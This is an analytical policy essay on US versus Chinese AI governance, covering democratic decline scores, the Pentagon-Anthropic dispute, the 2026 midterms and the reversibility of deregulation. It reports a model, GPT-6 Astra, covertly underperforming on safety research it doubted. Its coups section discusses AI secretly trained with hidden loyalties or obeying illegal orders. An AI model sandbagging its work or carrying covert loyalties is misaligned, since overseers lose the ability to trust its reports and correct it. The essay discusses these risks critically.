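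Nord and colleagues find that a score of Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over 100 years. Congress did little about the Anthropic dispute, which is consistent with this decline. But the score describes December 31, 2025, so it doesn't reflect the dispute or other events in 2026.

Scholars disagree about how far to trust these scores. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that more objective indicators, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, showed little decline in democracy worldwide. The experts who supply the scores may just have become more pessimistic. Researchers at V-Dem replied that leaders can weaken democracy in ways that such indicators miss, for example by intimidating judges while still holding elections.

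Nord and colleagues at V-Dem and the project's steering committee both report a historic decline in democracy in the United States, but they emphasize different global trends. Nord and colleagues warn that the level of democracy for the average person is back to where it was in 1978, a measure that gives populous countries more weight. The steering committee emphasizes that most countries are about as democratic as they were in 2015.

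Pessimistic experts could have exaggerated that decline, but their pessimism cannot explain the gap with China. America's score would be about 0.66 if they had overstated its fall by half, and 0.48, still about 12 times China's, if they had understated it by half. The scores are too imprecise for the ratio to mean much, but on any plausible reading an American leader faces far more resistance than a Chinese one.

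### Could AI make old checks useless?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could weaken these checks even in an established democracy. Like Aschenbrenner and Amodei, they worry that a leader who can replace soldiers, officials and engineers with AI no longer needs their consent.

AI can make an illegal plan much more likely to succeed by reducing the number of people it needs, even if those people are no less honest. Suppose a plan needs 100 people, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that all 100 go along is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If AI reduces the number to five, the chance is 77 percent. Both figures are rough because real people influence one another.

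Davidson and colleagues identify three ways this could happen:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of government or a company could replace human staff with AI systems that obey that person, even when the orders are illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone could train a model to serve them covertly. If the army and other developers then used that model, or used it to build new ones, the loyalty could spread.
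- **Exclusive access.** A small group could keep the best systems for itself and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy while everyone else had weaker ones.

The Anthropic dispute involves the first two dangers. A military that insists on models with no restrictions beyond the law could end up with systems that also help carry out illegal orders, unless someone trains them to distinguish legal orders from illegal ones. The Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude is a fear of hidden loyalty. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic intended to do this, but the general danger is real, and future companies may deserve less trust.

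"AI-Enabled Coups" proposes that developers and governments agree on rules that forbid AI systems from helping with coups, have independent experts inspect models for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most powerful systems. These are rules specific to AI, and the United States has few of them. They also differ from the safety rules that Trump repealed, which mainly concerned what a model could do rather than whom it served.

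A leader could do a lot of harm with AI before it can replace an army. Surveillance, censorship and selective prosecution are mostly office work, and AI can already do much of it. Replacing an army may take much longer, since Ding's argument that militaries take decades to absorb new technology applies here too, and generals will need soldiers until they can trust robots to hold a city.

Another reply is that AI would also help people resist abuses of power. Reporters could search millions of documents for signs of corruption, and a small legal charity could challenge many more government orders. AI might leave the balance of power unchanged if courts and opposition parties use systems about as good as the president's, but it would not if the government kept the best models to itself.

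Some people hope that AI systems will refuse to help with abuse, as a conscientious official might. Developers can train models to refuse openly under published rules, which voters and judges could examine. That would be a much better check than secret disobedience, which is dangerous even when the model's reasons are good. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse work on safety research it seemed to have ethical doubts about.

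The coup argument applies to China too, where few people can refuse the Communist Party and AI would leave even fewer. But America has more to lose, because so much of its advantage comes from people who can refuse their leaders. If AI replaced most of those people in both countries, the limits on American and Chinese leaders would become more similar.

### How much of the American advantage survives?

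The United States still has much of its advantage in preventing abuse of power. Anthropic could challenge the president in public and win in one court, and V-Dem still scores the two countries far apart. But the advantage is smaller than it was in 2024, and less secure than Aschenbrenner suggests when he appeals to more than 200 years of checks and balances.

For now, institutional decline weakens the claim that American AI leadership is safer more than the absence of AI rules does. Anthropic relied on free speech, fair procedure and procurement law, and Biden's reporting requirements would not have helped it. If judges defer to almost any claim of national security and Congress asks no questions, new AI rules will not restrain a president much. They might even help him, since a secretive administration with the power to stop dangerous models could use it against companies it dislikes.

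That balance could change as AI takes over more government work. Courts can protect officials who refuse illegal orders, but this safeguard is lost if those officials are replaced by AI systems that don't refuse. The missing rules on surveillance, hidden loyalties and illegal orders could then matter as much as the strength of older institutions. Those rules would be easiest to pass while Congress and the courts are still strong enough to enforce them.

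## Can elections reverse deregulation in time?

Elections can reverse American AI policy, but a full reversal takes years, and some harms would be permanent. In November 2026, voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Trump can veto their bills until his term ends in January 2029.

### The reversibility argument

The Trump administration's record shows how one government has handled AI, but an American lead could last through several. Congress, the courts, the states and regular elections remain after a president leaves office. The argument from reversibility is that if voters can replace officials who make bad AI policy, and voters or institutions can get that policy undone, a few years of deregulation are weak evidence of how safe a long American lead would be.

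The midterms gave the argument some support because they were evidence that American voters can still remove people from power. V-Dem's experts recorded a historic decline in American democracy in 2025, but the president's party still lost Congress a year later. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats (EconoTimes, *Peltola’s Alaska Victory Gives Democrats a 56-44 Senate Majority*, 2026) and won at least 258 of the 435 House seats (Associated Press, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026).

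Elections can also remove people who made good policy. Biden's executive order, which made developers report their training runs and test results, lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A Democratic president could restore those rules in 2029, and a Republican could revoke them again in 2033. American policy is therefore likely to change, but not necessarily for the better.

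A law passed by Congress is harder to undo than an executive order, because repealing it takes another law. That would protect a bad law from the next president as well as a good safety law. If Congress permanently barred the states from regulating frontier AI, voters who came to regret it might need several elections to get the ban repealed.

Some decisions also outlast the government that made them. In his first term, Trump appointed Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, the two appeals judges who ruled for the Pentagon against Anthropic in September 2026. Federal AI experts who lost their jobs in 2025 may not return when policy changes. Each government changes the institutions that are supposed to correct it, so the state is less separate from the government of the day than the reversibility argument implies.

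### What can Congress do from January 2027?

The new majorities can investigate without Trump's consent, but they need many Republican votes to make law without it. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) lists their main powers as investigating, negotiating spending, legislating and blocking the president's nominees.

| Power | What it takes | Can Trump stop it? |
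|---|---|---|
| Hearings and subpoenas | Control of a committee | No, but his officials can resist in court |
| Rejecting nominees | A Senate majority | No, but he can often use acting officials |
| Conditions on spending | Both chambers, normally with 60 senators | Yes, by veto, at the risk of a government shutdown |
| A new AI safety law | Both chambers, normally with 60 senators | Yes, by veto |
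| Overriding a veto | Two thirds of each chamber | No |

Trump keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) rightly stresses in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. If every member votes, overriding it takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need about 32 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

Hearings could start at once. Bracy explains in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that committee chairs will be able to set the agenda, demand documents and call technology executives to testify. The chairs could ask for the government's unpublished testing framework or its secret directive to Anthropic. Public questioning can also produce useful admissions. In early December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that the company's advanced chips had been smuggled to China,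 according to a report linked from Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

The White House can resist a subpoena longer than a company can. In April 2019, House Democrats subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel. He testified in June 2021, after Trump had left office. A similar delay now would last until 2029.

Congress has more leverage through spending bills. It could increase the budget of CAISI, the federal testing body, or bar the Justice Department from spending money on lawsuits against state AI laws. Trump could veto a bill with these terms, but parts of the government might then shut down. Congress would share the blame for a shutdown, so it would have to decide how much AI safety mattered compared with its other demands.

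### Will Congress pass a safety law?

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026) predicted the day after the election that a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027. He thinks it would require testing and government approval of the most powerful models. With 56 Democrats in the Senate, supporters need only four Republicans to reach 60 votes. He also thinks Trump might sign it, because the defeat could turn him against his closest advisers and because AI companies are toning down their opposition.

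Mandatory testing seems more likely than mandatory approval. Trump already has a voluntary testing program that Congress could make mandatory, but his June order ruled out licensing. A few Republicans are willing to break with the White House on AI. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

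Democrats broadly agree that Congress should act, but disagree about what it should do. On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader that the Senate was "acting too slowly". His letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026) asks for outside evaluation of AI models and a special Senate committee on AI, and suggests considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, replied with a plan to require independent evaluations and hold developers liable for the risks they create, according to Giella (2026).

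Some in the party want to go much further, and others are wary of going that far. Bracy contrasts progressives such as Bernie Sanders, who want to curb superintelligence and halt new data centers, with the moderate Scott Peters, who called the discussion "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact". These divisions have already hurt one bipartisan draft, which a leading House Democrat undercut in June, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

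The history of social media is another reason for doubt. The technology journalist Casey Newton points out that years of debate after the 2016 election produced no meaningful regulation from Congress, according to a summary of his article in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Judges and juries did most of the regulating instead. They could do the same for AI, but people usually sue after an injury, so lawsuits are a poor way to prevent a catastrophe.

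### Why has public opinion produced so little federal law?

Most Americans want more caution than their government has shown. In a poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In the same poll, 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

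The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026, according to the Pew Research Center. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) cite these figures in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* and blame Congress's inaction partly on the Senate's process. In 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine private "AI Insight Forums" that gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators. The resulting report emphasized funding for AI and included little on safeguards. Bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI systems and personal data then stalled.

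Hickok and Rotenberg objected to the private meetings at the time, so they have some stake in this explanation. Open hearings might have helped, but they would not have changed the Senate's 60-vote rule, and Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning the negotiations. The parties also could not expect many votes for passing a law, because few Americans think either one is better at handling AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders.

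Concern about AI also covers many issues. In an NBC News exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, and a voter angry about electricity bills may not care how a company tests its models for biological risks. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Hickok and Rotenberg count 46 of 47 local ballot measures in which voters favored restricting data centers, but no ballot offered voters a similar choice about safety testing.

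### What did the AI industry's election money buy?

AI money supported both sides of the debate over regulation. AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

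Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's frontier AI law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the opponents of regulation defeated one of its best-known supporters without electing someone who shared their view.

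The networks then largely avoided close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future's main exception was South Carolina, where affiliated groups spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost.

The defeats are weak evidence that AI money doesn't work. Most Republicans whom either network supported lost, so the national swing to Democrats probably explains many of the losses. The spending can also influence politicians who weren't targeted. A member of Congress who saw millions of dollars spent against Bores might decide not to push for AI regulation. Hashim expects the fear of such spending to fade after the election, which would remove one obstacle to a federal law.

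### Some harms cannot be voted out

Although a new Congress can repeal a law, nobody can recall a dangerous model after thousands of people have copied its weights. Voters also cannot undo a catastrophe that kills millions of people, and they might be unable to remove leaders who use AI to entrench themselves. Hickenlooper's letter similarly warns of consequences that are "both profound and irreversible".

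Some invented numbers show how much the timing matters. Suppose that from January 2027, weak policy adds a 2 percent chance each year of an irreversible harm. The chance of avoiding that harm for *n* years is 0.98ⁿ, so the added risk is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

The table applies this to the ten years ending in January 2037.

| What happens to weak policy | Years it lasts | Added risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
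| A new president ends it in January 2029 | 2 | 4.0% |
| Its replacement takes another year to write | 3 | 5.9% |
| It ends in January 2029 but returns from 2033 to 2037 | 6 | 11.4% |
| Nobody ends it | 10 | 18.3% |

Reversing the policy in 2029 would avoid more than three quarters of the added risk, a large benefit that a country unable to change course would not get. But no election could remove the 4 percent risk that people had already run by then.

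The one-year delay in the table is realistic, because Biden's Commerce Department never finished its reporting rule while his order was in force. Congress could shorten the wait by passing a law before 2029, and states can act in the meantime. Democrats won more governorships, attorney general posts and state legislative chambers in November, so Bracy expects more state activity on AI. He quotes a lawyer who says the Trump administration helped defeat AI bills in Utah and Florida in the past year.

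The example assumes that the danger is the same every year. If the most dangerous period comes early, elections help less. Suppose weak policy adds 5 percent a year in 2027 and 2028, and 1 percent a year after that. The added risk would reach almost 10 percent by January 2029 and about 17 percent over ten years. A reversal in 2029 would therefore avoid less than half of the ten-year total. If the danger instead grows slowly and peaks in the 2030s, a reversal in 2029 would avoid nearly all of the added risk.

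People who think a lead in AI could become permanent cannot dismiss the current administration's record on the grounds that voters will replace it. If a lead of a year or two at the right moment could settle who dominates the world, the president in office at that moment matters far more than the next three. The argument that elections can reverse deregulation fits better with Ding's view that countries take decades to put a new technology to full use, but on that view it matters less which country leads.

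### China can change course too

Authoritarian governments can also correct mistakes. In late November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against COVID-19 lockdowns. On December 7, the government dropped most of the "zero-COVID" rules that it had defended for nearly three years. Congress rarely reverses a major policy in two weeks. If the Chinese government decided that an AI system was too dangerous, it could probably act even faster to order every Chinese developer to stop.

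But the end of zero-COVID also shows the weakness of relying on the people at the top. China's leaders kept the policy through most of 2022 despite its growing costs, then dropped it with little warning, when many older people had not received a booster shot. The protesters could pressure Xi Jinping but could not vote him out. He had begun a third term as Party leader a few weeks before the protests.

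Elections are too slow to stop an AI accident, but they can help against abuse of power. To stop an accident, a government mainly needs to recognize the danger and act quickly. China may be able to do this at least as quickly as the United States, where the directive to Anthropic showed that a president can remove a model within days. But leaders who use AI to silence their critics have no reason to reverse themselves, so it matters a great deal that Americans can replace their leaders and Chinese citizens cannot.

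### Do policy swings weaken American promises?

A country that often changes its policies also finds it harder to make lasting promises. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and began leaving again in 2025. It withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, three years after helping to negotiate it. Chinese officials considering a deal to slow AI development in both countries have to ask whether the next American president would keep it.

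Allies have a similar problem. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, suggests that the midterms could bring closer ties between the United States and Europe on AI. But a European government that based its rules on American safety standards in 2027 could find that the United States had dropped them a few years later.

Foreign governments can be more confident that the United States will keep trying to lead in AI. Gioino (2026) reports in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* that Hickenlooper, one of the Democrats most interested in regulation, wants to race China while regulating frontier models as strictly as airplanes or nuclear weapons. Beijing may therefore see rivalry as a stable part of American policy, while expecting safety policy to depend on the last election. That gives China less reason to trust an offer of joint restraint, even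 from a president who means it.

Congress could make American promises more believable by writing them into law. A treaty would carry more weight than an agreement between two presidents, but it needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting, which few controversial treaties get. An agreement that lets each country check the other's compliance would depend less on trust, because China could respond as soon as it saw the United States break its word. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September may survive a change of president, since each government gains from a quick warning whatever it thinks of the other.
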